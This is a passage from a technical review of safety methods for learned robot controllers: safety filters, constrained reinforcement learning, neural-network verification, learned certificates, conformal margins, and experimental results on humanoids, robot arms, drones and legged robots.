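Here Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the range the filter considers possible. The term εₜ is the probability that the filter miscalculates the permitted set at step t, and η is the risk left over from the original safety analysis, such as the risk that a fallback controller doesn't work as designed. The policy doesn't appear in the formula, so replacing it doesn't change the bound, even mid-trip. A poor policy only makes the filter reject more commands.

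The sum over steps can grow quickly. At ten decisions a second, a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake per decision adds up to a bound of 3.6% per hour. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a calculation without random sampling that always gives a set that is safe for the whole range of possible states. This makes every εₜ zero and leaves only Γ and η.

The guarantee also requires Γ to hold for every policy. Suppose engineers measure a person detector's errors while the old policy keeps the robot in the middle of the pavement. If a new policy drives close to walls, the detector may pick up people later and at worse angles. The measured error rate then no longer applies, even though the filter has not changed. The proof covers the new policy only if the company can show that the detector's error bound still holds under it.

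### When sensors cannot tell two situations apart

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that no filter can avoid. Imagine dry paving and a thin film of ice that look alike to the delivery robot. Travelling at 2 m/s is safe on the first and unsafe on the second. Let α now stand for the probability that the filter permits 2 m/s on the ice, and β for the probability that it refuses 2 m/s on dry paving. The number δ measures how well the sensor readings distinguish the two surfaces, from 0 if they give identical readings to 1 if they never give the same ones. Then

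α + β + δ ≥ 1

The filter's decision depends only on the readings, so its probability of permitting 2 m/s can differ between the surfaces by at most δ. That probability is 1 − β on dry paving and at most α on ice, so 1 − β − α ≤ δ.

If the readings are identical on ice and dry paving, a filter that may permit 2 m/s on ice only 1% of the time has to refuse that speed on dry paving at least 99% of the time. With δ = 0.6, it still has to refuse at least 39% of the time. Removing this trade-off takes better information rather than better software. A short brake test, for example, would give different readings on the two surfaces and so increase δ.

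A designer who can't improve the sensors can exclude ice from the operational design domain, for example by keeping the robot indoors whenever the temperature is near freezing. The robot could also use only commands that are safe on both surfaces, which at a friction coefficient of 0.2 means staying below 1.66 m/s everywhere. If no command is safe on both, the filter has to hand over to the fallback controller, which must itself be safe on both. Full braking from 2 m/s takes 1.62 m on the slick surface, so the robot has to slow down before an obstacle appears.

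## Proofs about the learned policy itself

A safety filter corrects a policy's commands without changing the policy. Engineers can instead try to make the policy satisfy the constraint without a filter, either by building the constraint into training or by checking the trained policy mathematically. If this works, nothing has to interrupt the machine. This approach is most attractive where a filter has no safe command to switch to, as with a humanoid in the middle of a step.

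### Training with a price on violations

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to earn as much reward as possible. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a limit on expected cost:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π over a run, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the budget. For the delivery robot, the reward could be points for quick deliveries and the cost could be 1 for each collision.

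Most methods turn the limit into a price. They look for the policy that maximises J(π) − λJ_c(π), and after each round of training they adjust the price λ, known as a multiplier:

λ ← λ + s(J_c(π) − d)

The step size s is a small positive number, so λ rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under, but never below zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, calls this multiplier a "learned price of constraint violation".

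Suppose a robot can drive fast, for a reward of 10 and 0.25 expected collisions per trip, or slowly, for a reward of 8 and 0.05 expected collisions. The limit is 0.1. Training subtracts the expected collisions, times a multiplier, from the reward. While the multiplier is below 10, fast driving scores better but exceeds the limit, so the multiplier rises. Once it passes 10, slow driving scores better and stays under the limit, so the multiplier falls. Training can swing between the two indefinitely. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute these swings to the multiplier always lagging behind the policy's latest behaviour. They reduce the swings by adding a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect immediately.

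### What a limit on the average permits

A policy that collides on one trip in ten meets a budget of 0.1 expected collisions per trip. So does a policy that drives fast on a quarter of its trips, colliding on 25% of them, and slowly on the rest, colliding on 5%, because 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.1. A thousand robots making ten trips a day under either policy would average a thousand collisions a day and still meet the budget used in training.

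A much smaller budget is hard to train for. With d = 0.0001, a policy exactly on budget collides about once in 10,000 practice trips, so a batch of a thousand trips usually contains no collisions and provides almost no information for adjusting the multiplier.

Many methods also discount later costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a collision at step 230 counts as 0.1. At ten steps a second, the robot could collide 23 seconds into every trip and still be within budget. Brunke and colleagues classify limits on expected cost under the weakest of their three levels of safety, where the method only encourages the policy to satisfy the constraint.

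Zhang and colleagues tried to make the requirement stricter by applying it to each state separately. A neural network sets a different penalty weight for each state, so a wide margin on an empty street can't offset a near miss at a crossing. On eight simulated tasks, their method balanced reward and safety better than the methods they compared it with. But they relaxed the constraint to a tolerance of 0.1 to keep the policies from becoming too cautious.

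Another approach is to cut off the reward after a violation. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a four-legged robot with an arm, trained for the Moon's surface. During training, breaking a hard constraint always ended the reward, while breaking a soft constraint ended it with a probability that grew with the size of the violation. A policy trained this way will generally still break soft constraints when the extra reward outweighs the expected loss, so these constraints act as strong preferences rather than guarantees.

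According to the paper, a policy cannot trade a hard constraint for reward if violating the constraint cuts off all reward. That is true only when an action is certain to cause a violation. If the action only risks one, the expected reward can still favor taking it. For example, a route worth 110 points with a 5% chance of losing everything has an expected value of 104.5, which beats a safe route worth 100.

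Even a strict limit on how often a policy may violate its constraints allows some violations. *PPO-EAL* (2026) reports training a four-legged robot with such limits on its position, velocity and torque constraints. The strictest was 0.005%, which at ten steps a second allows one violation every 33 minutes.

Most evidence for these methods comes from simulation, but in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), constraints on jerky movement carried over to a real Unitree G1 on varied terrain. Learning on the real machine is harder still, because the robot may violate constraints before it has learned to satisfy them. According to *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), earlier constrained methods had not guaranteed close to zero violations, especially during learning. The paper's method aims to keep the robot within its constraints throughout learning, and the experiments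 include training a real four-legged robot.

Constrained training is still useful because a safety filter has to intervene less often when the policy seldom approaches the limit. But engineers have to examine the finished network before they can claim that the policy never breaks the limit.

### Bounding a network by hand

Neural-network verification calculates what a network can output over a whole region of inputs. Unlike a test, which tries one input at a time, a proof covers every input in the region, including those nobody has thought of.

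Take a network with a single neuron that sets the delivery robot's speed u, in m/s, from the distance D to an obstacle, in metres, and a wetness reading w between 0 and 1:

u = max(0, 2D − 0.5w − 0.4)

Suppose the speed must stay below 1 m/s whenever the obstacle is 0.4 to 0.6 m away. The sum increases with distance and decreases with wetness, so its largest value is 2 × 0.6 − 0 − 0.4 = 0.8, at the greatest distance and lowest wetness. Its smallest value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.1, at the shortest distance and highest wetness, and the neuron turns this into zero. The speed therefore lies between 0 and 0.8 m/s for every combination of inputs in the region, which proves the property.

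With more neurons, this simple method becomes too pessimistic. Consider a network that matches speed to a number x but is meant to cap it at 0.5 m/s:

u = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5)

For x between 0 and 1, the first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5. If the verifier treats the terms as unrelated, it must combine the largest first term with the smallest second term, so it can prove only that u is at most 1. Those two values never occur together, because both terms depend on the same x.

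Modern verifiers tighten the result by carrying linear formulas through the network instead of plain ranges, and by splitting difficult regions into smaller ones. If the verifier splits this region at x = 0.5, the second term is zero in the lower half, so u = x and is at most 0.5. In the upper half, both terms are positive, so u = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Together, these two results prove that u stays within the cap across the whole region.

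This combination, called branch and bound, can in principle settle any such question for networks built from neurons like these. But if n neurons could be either on or off over the region, there are up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Good linear bounds let the verifier discard most of these patterns, but sometimes too many remain to check.

### Network sizes in the 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools in an annual competition. The table gives the sizes of some of the problems the tools attempted, though they did not solve all of them.

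| Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Certify simple control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| Advise aircraft on turns that avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Control a taxiing aircraft from generated camera images | 203,000 | 4 |
| Estimate the distance to a vehicle in generated images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Classify photographs | 138 million | 150,528 |

The size of the network is hard to interpret without the size of the region over which a property must hold. Some properties for the largest network allow only a single pixel to change, while the control certificates must hold over the machine's entire bounded range of states.

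The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties in the main part of the competition and found counterexamples to another 1,182. It gave one wrong or unsupported answer. Seven other tools also gave at least one such answer, and an unfinished newcomer gave 955. Verifiers can have bugs, and wrongly reporting a property as proved is worse than giving no answer. The organisers therefore want tools to eventually output proofs that a separate, simpler program can check.

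Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a robot's computer rounds its results. An output very close to the limit may therefore satisfy it in the proof but violate it on the robot, so a designer should prove a slightly stricter limit than the robot needs.

### Adding the machine to the proof

Each command changes the state from which the policy chooses the next, so a limit on one command does not show that the machine will avoid unsafe states. Closed-loop verification therefore combines the policy network with a model of the machine. It starts with a box containing every possible initial state, calculates a box containing every state the machine could reach one step later, and repeats. If no box contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe for that number of steps.

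Each box is usually a little too large, and the excess grows from step to step. Eventually a box may touch an unsafe state that the machine could never reach, and the result is then inconclusive.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extended branch and bound to the whole control loop. In one test problem, a small network controls a car travelling at about 30 m/s behind another that brakes abruptly. The gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the controlled car travels in 1.4 seconds. Their tool proved this for 5 seconds of driving, over a range of starting positions and speeds. The proof took half a second to compute, compared with 111 seconds for an older tool.

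The evaluation covered twelve problems with between two and twelve state variables. In four of them the property was false, and those tested only how well the tool could calculate the boxes. The tool proved the property in six of the other eight, and none of those six had more than six state variables. None of the six tools in the comparison could prove the property for a quadrotor with twelve state variables, although its controller has fewer than 10,000 parameters.

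The delivery robot's position, heading and speed make four state variables, and each pedestrian's position and velocity add four more, so two pedestrians bring the total to twelve. The cruise-control proof also covers only the first 5 seconds of a model that advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it does not rule out a violation after 5 seconds or between steps.

### Learned certificates

A certificate removes the time limit by replacing a long calculation with a condition on a single step. The barrier functions used in safety filters can do this for a policy too. As in a filter, h is negative in every unsafe state, but here the policy's own command must keep it from falling below zero:

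h(x) ≥ 0 implies h(f(x, π(x))) ≥ 0

If this holds everywhere, a system that starts in a state where h is at least zero will stay in such states for as long as the model is accurate.

Engineers can train a neural network to serve as h, then combine it with the policy and the model of the machine into one large network for a verifier to check. The verifier searches for a state that breaks the condition. If it finds one, the engineers add that state to the training data and try again. If it proves that no such state exists, they have a certificate, which is valid even though h was learned. One set of problems in the 2026 competition required such proofs for nine control tasks with up to six state variables.

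Strong random disturbances can make this condition impossible to meet, because a rare gust may push the machine out of any set. A supermartingale certificate requires less. It is a function V whose expected value never rises from one step to the next:

E[V(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ] ≤ V(xₖ)

If V is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most V(x₀), its starting value. The same reasoning shows that a gambler in a fair game has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever turning £1 into £1,000. A starting value of 0.001 therefore limits the total risk to 0.001, however long the run lasts. This constraint is probabilistic, but it is far stronger than a limit on the risk at each step.

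Similar functions can prove that a machine reaches its goal. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts 10 units from its target and stops within 1 unit of it. At each step, the robot moves 0.01 units forward with probability 3/4 and otherwise slips back 0.01 units. Its distance from the target shrinks by an average of 0.005 units per step, so it is certain to arrive eventually, and takes about 1,800 steps on average. If part of the route is a hill where the robot slips more often, the certificate no longer holds there.

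### Watching a certificate at run time

The engineers who proved the certificate may not have known about a hill where the robot works. A monitor can check for such mistaken assumptions while the robot is running, but a single slip doesn't show that the certificate is wrong, because the certificate allows for some slips.

Giacobbe and colleagues treat the problem as a betting game. The monitor starts with a balance of 1 and stakes part of it on each step. If it stakes half, a slip multiplies the balance by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, as the certificate assumes, the balance stays at 1 on average. The balance then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so an alarm set at 100 is equally unlikely to ever go off falsely, even if the monitor runs for years.

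If the robot slips 75% of the time, the balance typically reaches 100 after about 22 steps. If it slips 35% of the time, this takes nearly 190 steps. The robot still makes progress at the lower slip rate, but more slowly than the certificate requires. An alarm therefore means that the proof no longer applies, and the designer has to decide whether that justifies a stop.

The 1% limit applies only to false alarms, not to how long the monitor takes to detect a real change, and a robot can fall during those 22 steps. The monitor also needs the robot's state, which a camera alone may not provide reliably.

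### Pedestrians are not defined in pixels

The most serious objection to proofs about learned policies is that the property to be proved can be hard to specify. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. To prove that a policy brakes whenever the image shows a pedestrian, someone has to define mathematically which combinations of those numbers show a pedestrian. A correct definition would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the robot could use it instead of the network.

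Researchers usually prove only that a network gives the same answer when an image changes very slightly. In one set of competition problems, an indoor robot's camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. The delivery robot travels at 2 m/s and takes ten images a second, so its camera moves 20,000 times as far between images. Such proofs can rule out some strange failures, but they don't cover a different pedestrian, or even the same one a step further on.

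A perception contract states what the detector must deliver and under what conditions, for instance "in daylight, the estimated distance to any person within 5 m is correct to within 10 cm". Engineers can then prove that the controller is safe for every estimate the contract allows, using only distances and speeds rather than pixels. Zheng and colleagues recommend that contracts also require the detector to report "unknown" when the conditions don't hold, so that the rest of the system doesn't rely on a guess. Someone still has to show separately that the detector meets its contract, and this was most of the difficulty in the original problem.

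Another approach is to generate the images from a simplified state. In the taxiing problem, the state is the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. An image generator turns these two numbers, and two more that vary the surroundings, into a camera image, which goes to the controller. The generator and controller together form a network with four inputs, which makes it easy to state a property such as "steer back towards the line" in terms of those inputs. The proof covers every image the generator can produce within the chosen ranges, but it doesn't cover a fuel truck on the taxiway if the generator never learned to produce images of one.

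Engineers can also derive a statistical bound from the detector's measured errors, for example with conformal prediction, which needs few assumptions. To obtain a 99% bound from 999 test images, they sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 990th. If a new image comes from the same conditions as the test images, the probability that its error is within this bound is at least 99%. The bound can also vary with the state, for example by allowing larger errors at greater distances.

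A missed pedestrian counts as an infinite error here, so if the detector misses people in more than 1% of the test images, the 99% bound is infinite and the controller can't use it. Even when the bound is finite, a 1% failure rate per image means it fails on six images a minute at ten images a second, often in a row. The 99% is also an average over all the conditions in the test, so the bound may fail far more often at dusk than at noon.

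For a pavement robot, the most practical approach is probably to combine a proof about the controller with a perception contract that has a statistical bound. The resulting constraint is probabilistic and only as reliable as the match between the test images and the street. The generator gives a stronger proof, but for a narrower range of conditions, so it suits an aircraft on a marked taxiway better than a robot among shoppers.

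### What retraining does to an existing proof

A proof about a network applies only to one exact set of parameters. Suppose retraining raises the weight on distance in the one-neuron example from 2 to 2.4. The highest speed becomes 2.4 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.04 m/s, and the property no longer holds. The change doesn't look dangerous, and a few test drives might miss the violation, because the speed exceeds the limit only when the obstacle is almost 0.6 m away and the ground is nearly dry.

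The specification and the model of the machine stay the same after retraining, so engineers can rerun the verifier on the new network. This may take half a second, as in the cruise-control example, or nearly 15 minutes, as in one of Akinwande and colleagues' navigation problems. The run may also be inconclusive, even if the new policy is safe. The company then has to keep the old version, retrain again or find a better verifier.

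An old certificate function h still works for a new policy if the new policy's commands satisfy the condition, so engineers should check h against the new policy before training another certificate.

A margin in the original proof can also help when the network is updated. The old one-neuron network never exceeded 0.8 m/s. If a verifier shows that the new version's output differs from the old one's by at most 0.1 m/s anywhere in the region, the new version can't exceed 0.9 m/s and the property still holds. This comparison requires a property that refers to more than one network, which the format the competition adopted in 2026 allows.

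Perception contracts need the same care. Zheng and colleagues advise giving them version numbers and updating them whenever the model, its training data or its operating conditions change. A statistical bound measured on the old detector doesn't carry over to a new one.

A company that updates its policy every week will usually get more from a proof about the filter, because that proof still holds when the policy's parameters change. Verifying the network itself is better suited to small parts that seldom change, such as a learned fallback controller or the barrier function inside the filter.

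## Experiments in simulation, laboratories and the field

A proof about a safety filter holds only if the machine meets the proof's conditions, and one way to check is to run the machine and count violations. Some teams count each time a joint exceeds its torque limit, others count collisions, and others count moments when a collision would have been too hard if one had happened. Violation rates from different experiments therefore can't be compared. It is more useful to compare the same machine with and without protection.

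### Joint limits on a walking humanoid

In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) put a barrier-function filter around a learned walking policy on a Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 motorised joints. They had already trained the policy to respect joint position and torque limits by randomly cutting training runs short when it broke one. They ran the policy for about a minute each with and without the filter, both on the real robot and in simulation. The table gives violations per second.

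| Limit | Real robot, policy alone | Real robot, with filter | Simulation, policy alone | Simulation, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 3.14 | 0 |

Total violations on the real robot fell by 92%, but nearly all of the improvement was in torque, a constraint on the command. The filter removed only about a quarter of the violations of the joint speed limit, which is harder to enforce because it constrains the state. A second version of the filter, designed to preserve the policy's intended accelerations instead of its torques, raised the rate to 1.32 violations per second.

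To measure how much the filter interfered with the task, the team ran 200 simulated trials per controller from matched starting conditions and commanded the robot to walk fast. With the policy alone, 84% of trials ended in a joint-limit violation and 16% in a collision between parts of the robot, and the median trial lasted 2.59 seconds. With the filter, neither happened and the median rose to 3.10 seconds, but every trial ended in a fall. The constraints protected the robot's joints and motors but did not require it to stay upright, and a fall is more dangerous to a person standing beside the robot than either of the failures the filter prevented.

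### An arm that works around people's hands

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested a Franka robot arm on three tasks close to people. Its policies learned to imitate 50 human demonstrations per task. A filter repeatedly checked whether the arm could still stop, or slow to a harmless speed, before a person moving at an assumed maximum speed could reach it. If the arm couldn't, the filter slowed it while keeping it on the path the policy had chosen.

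The limits were on impact energy, which stands in here for force. The team ran 30 trials per setting.

| Task | Energy limit | Time in violation without filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks beside a person | Zero (no contact while moving) | 67% | 77% | 80% |
| Take a block from a hand | 0.265 J, or 0.014 J if the hand could be trapped | 32% | 100% | 97% |
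| The same, with a vision-language policy | The same | 41% | 77% | 80% |
| Put a fork into a mouth | 0.001 J | 85% | 63% | 63% |

With the filter, the time in violation was zero in every row. The limit for the fork is very strict because the worst case is a fork in the eye. A moving part with an effective mass of 2 kg has to stay below about 3 cm/s.

A violation in this table means a collision above the limit was possible at that moment, not that one occurred. The team calculated the energy from the arm's motion and did not measure forces on anyone. For the counted feeding trials, they used a printed face with a hole for the mouth. The result is good evidence that the filter enforced its rule without impairing performance on the task, but weaker evidence that contact with the arm is harmless.

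In block sorting, success fell to 43% when the team used a barrier-function filter instead of braking the arm along its path. The barrier-function filter pushed the arm sideways, away from the person and into positions that no demonstration had covered, and the policy often failed to recover. Braking along the path avoids this. The policy's inputs were camera images and joint angles, not speeds, so slowing the arm did not produce unfamiliar inputs.

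An energy limit suits a brief impact. For massage, cutting or polishing, where the robot keeps pressing, the survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes limits on the size of the force, how fast it rises and the total impulse, with separate limits for fragile surfaces. It also reports that recordings of failures and near misses during contact are scarce, which makes such limits hard to learn from data.

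### Drones and legged robots that have to dodge

Flying at high speed exposes the assumptions behind a safety filter. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a drone to fly among obstacles using a depth camera, rewarding it for keeping clear of them. They added a barrier-function filter only after training. At each speed, they flew 400 simulated trials with the filter and 400 without it.

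| Target speed | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.75% |
| 5 m/s | 94% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 52.25% | 75% |
| 9 m/s | 37.25% | 47.5% |

The filter slowed the drone only slightly, from an average of 6.99 to 6.79 m/s at the 7 m/s setting. The team describes it as strictly enforcing collision avoidance, yet more than half of the flights at 9 m/s failed. In some failures, especially at low speed, the drone probably got stuck. At high speed, it is more likely that the filter's conditions no longer held. The filter uses only the nearest obstacle point in recent camera data, and its published inequality doesn't limit the drone's acceleration, so it can command a swerve that the rotors can't produce.

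On real indoor courses 15 m long, the filtered drone failed in one of 40 flights at 5 m/s and three of 40 at 7 m/s. The team also flew it more than 35 m through a forest at an average of 7 m/s, but did not fly it there without the filter for comparison.

Other outdoor results also come from small numbers of flights. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) reports 20 outdoor flights by a learned policy, five of them under trees, covering 589 m without a crash. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) reports 15 successful missions out of 15 in a medium-density forest, at about 1 m/s. These flights show that learned navigation can work outdoors, but they are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. Even if the 20 crash-free flights were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the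 crash rate would be about 14% per flight.

In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) compared three filters on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, by rolling balls at it. One filter planned a short way ahead, one corrected the command at each instant, and one did both in turn.

| Test | Planning filter | Instant filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball at 1.5 m/s | 60% avoided | 30% | 100% |
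| Two balls at 1 m/s | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Three balls at 1.5 m/s | 70% | 50% | 80% |

The planning filter updated too slowly for fast balls. The instant filter used a model in which the robot could change speed instantly, so the robot started to dodge too late. The two filters combined still failed in a fifth of the three-ball trials.

Part of its success came from better mapping, since a filter can only steer a robot around obstacles that appear on its map. When a ball rolled through the scene, a standard map showed only 25% of the occupied cells, while the team's map showed 98%. The team also filmed the robot avoiding a football on slippery turf, a dog and a pedestrian, but did not report the number of trials. All the filters sat above the robot's own walking controller, so the experiment tested the filters more than any learned navigation policy.

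### From simulated to real violation rates

The H1 experiment is unusual because it measured violation rates for one controller both in simulation and on hardware. Without the filter, the real robot had about three times as many violations as the simulated one. With the filter, the simulated robot had none, but the real one still had 0.80 per second.

Muraccioli and colleagues found that the real robot weighed over 8 kg more than its official model, a difference of more than 10%. They corrected the model only approximately. The H1 also has no force sensors, so the filter had to estimate outside forces from the robot's motion. The estimate lagged whenever a foot hit the ground.

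Their analysis gives the size of the resulting violation. Suppose the errors change a joint's acceleration by at most δ, and the filter restricts the approach to the speed limit at a rate λ (the α of the barrier inequality). A joint that starts within its speed limit then exceeds it by at most

δ/λ

For example, with δ = 20 rad/s² and λ = 50 per second, the excess is at most 0.4 rad/s. A designer who knows δ can set the software's limit 0.4 rad/s below the real one so that the real limit holds. But δ is hard to know for a foot landing on an unfamiliar surface.

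*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, a 2026 study of small drones, took this approach with distance. The policy received a radius of 0.30 m for each obstacle instead of the real 0.16 m, to allow for the drone's own size, its tracking error and the differences from simulation. A drone entered an enlarged zone in four of 18 real flights, but no propeller came within 3 cm of an obstacle's rim in any flight. The margin did not stop two drones from touching when they met in a narrow opening, because both were accurately following commands that had converged.

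A controller sometimes does worse in simulation than in real tests. The filtered drone succeeded in 75% of simulated flights at 7 m/s and in 37 of 40 real ones, but the simulated scenes were 64 m long and the real courses 15 m, so the difference probably comes from the courses. The humanoid did much better in simulation, getting up in 99% of simulated attempts and one real attempt in ten. These results give no standard factor for converting a simulated violation rate into a real one.

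### Training with the filter, or adding it later

A team can run the filter during training, during use, or both. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on a simple simulated robot that had to cross a flat area full of obstacles, and tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

| What training included | Success with filter in use | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
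| Filter and a penalty for needing it | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with a filter performed worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained without one. During training, the filter had replaced dangerous commands before they could cause a collision, so nothing discouraged the policy from proposing them. A penalty for each correction teaches the policy to avoid such commands. Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid with this penalty, and it climbed outdoor stairs without a filter, though they give no trial counts. Even with the penalty, removing the filter in the obstacle test raised the failure rate from 1% to 7%, which is a large increase to accept for saving some computation.

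Adding a safety filter only after training can keep a robot safe but leave it stuck. Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, trained simulated drones to imitate an expert controller in narrow mazes. They flew 108 trials for each combination of training data and method. No filtered drone touched a wall, but the number that reached the goal varied.

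| Training examples | Filter in training and use | Filter added only in use | No filter at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 102 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 102 | 102 |

With the least data, adding the filter afterwards cut arrivals from 90 to 60. In the team's example, the filter changed the policy's command to zero acceleration and the drone came to rest. Its sensor readings then stayed the same, so the policy repeated the command and the filter cancelled it indefinitely. A delivery robot that stopped this way halfway across a road would keep its distance from every obstacle but create a new hazard.

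With more data, training with the filter no longer had an advantage, and adding the filter after training worked slightly better, though that reversal may be chance. Every count in the table is a multiple of six, the number of starting states per maze, which suggests that a policy usually either succeeded from all six or failed from all six. The 108 flights may therefore provide only about as much information as 18 independent ones. At that sample size, the difference between 17 and 10 successes is probably meaningful, but the difference between 17 and 15 is not.

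The filter's benefit was clearer in a larger test on 72 other mazes. The unfiltered policy with the least training data hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. With the filter added, the same policy never hit a wall, but it reached the goal less often. The safety guarantee did not always hold in simulated gusts, which pushed some drones out of their safe region even though every command had satisfied the filter.

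Results from other machines also favour using both. *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026) measures a two-legged robot's violations of a foot-placement limit relative to those of an unprotected policy. The score was 0.23 with only a filter, 0.13 with only a safety reward in training, and zero with both. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), simulated cars trained behind a filter had no violations and earned at least as much reward as cars using the other methods tested.

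*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) argues for using the same filter in training and in use, so that the policy learns to choose actions the filter will not override. A company that tightens its filter after an incident therefore needs to retest task performance as well as safety, because the old policy may stall in places where it used to pass.

### Setting a margin from past errors

The conformal methods that can bound a detector's errors can also set a filter's margin from a record of past predictions. Suppose the delivery robot predicts its stopping distance each time it brakes and records how far it overshoots. Nineteen overshoots, sorted and in centimetres, are

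0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9

For a margin that holds with at least 90% probability, engineers rank the 19 earlier overshoots from smallest to largest and take the one in position (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, which is 7 cm. If the next stop resembles the earlier ones, its overshoot is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and at least 18 of those places correspond to an overshoot of no more than 7 cm. The filter therefore adds 7 cm to each predicted stopping distance.

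Then the leaves fall and every overshoot doubles. Only 10 of the 19 recorded overshoots, those of 3 cm or less, would still fit within the 7 cm margin when doubled, so the margin now fails on about 47% of stops instead of 10%. The calculation cannot detect this change because it assumes that the next stop resembles the recorded ones.

Adaptive conformal inference corrects the margin during operation. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, give the standard rule:

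αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + γ(α − eₖ)

α is the target error rate, αₖ is the rate used to choose the margin at step k, and γ is a step size. eₖ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₖ by 0.045, which widens the margin, and each success raises αₖ by 0.005.

Three misses in a row lower αₖ from 0.1 to −0.035. When αₖ is below zero, the rule applies the largest margin the designer has provided, which for the delivery robot may mean standing still. If that margin covers every possible overshoot, αₖ cannot fall below −0.045. The number of misses in T stops is then at most 0.1T + 2.9, so the robot has at most 12 misses in its first 100 stops, in any weather.

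This guarantee limits only the total number of misses, so most of the robot's 12 misses could happen on one icy street. αₖ also rises over a long stretch of easy ground, so the robot may reach the ice with a margin of less than 7 cm.

The standard rule also treats a miss of 1 cm the same as a miss of 50 cm. Wu and colleagues replace eₖ with eₖ(1 + βc), where c is the severity of any constraint violation, from 0 to 1, and β sets how much severity matters. With β = 4, a miss that causes a violation of severity 0.5 counts three times as much as one that causes no violation, and lowers αₖ by 0.145. They tested the rule on four simulated systems. The table gives the share of steps in violation for one of them, a car on a hill.

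| Target error rate | Standard rule | Severity-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

Both rules stayed well within the target, partly because a wrong prediction does not always lead to a violation. At each target, the weighted rule had far fewer violations and a slightly worse task score. But the standard rule with a 1% target did better than the weighted rule with a 10% target on violations, severity and task score. At least on this task, a designer could get much of the weighted rule's benefit by choosing a stricter target. Neither rule enforces a hard constraint, and none of these tests used a real machine.

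### Constraints of meaning

A robot can stay within every limit on speed, force and distance and still scald someone. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, give the hypothetical example of a humanoid in a care home that is asked for a "nice and toasty" bath. A robot could make a similar mistake by handing over a knife blade first or bringing a resident someone else's pills. Whether these actions are safe depends on what the objects are, what they are for and who receives them.

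Once somebody has thought of such a hazard, engineers can often turn part of it into an ordinary constraint. The robot can use a thermometer to check the bath against a fixed maximum temperature, and it can check the barcode on the pill box against the resident's prescription. The knife is harder, because the robot has to recognise which end is the blade before a filter can limit where the blade points. The most difficult hazards are those that nobody has listed, such as a hot pan on a plastic chair.

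Google DeepMind calls this problem semantic action safety in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a report on its robot models. With the report, it released the first ASIMOV datasets, which test whether a model recognises such dangers. In the report's tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model, performed about as well as Gemini Robotics-ER, a version adapted to robots, on pictured scenes and on scenarios from injury reports. The report describes both models' understanding as strong, but both now have successors, and the benchmark has changed.

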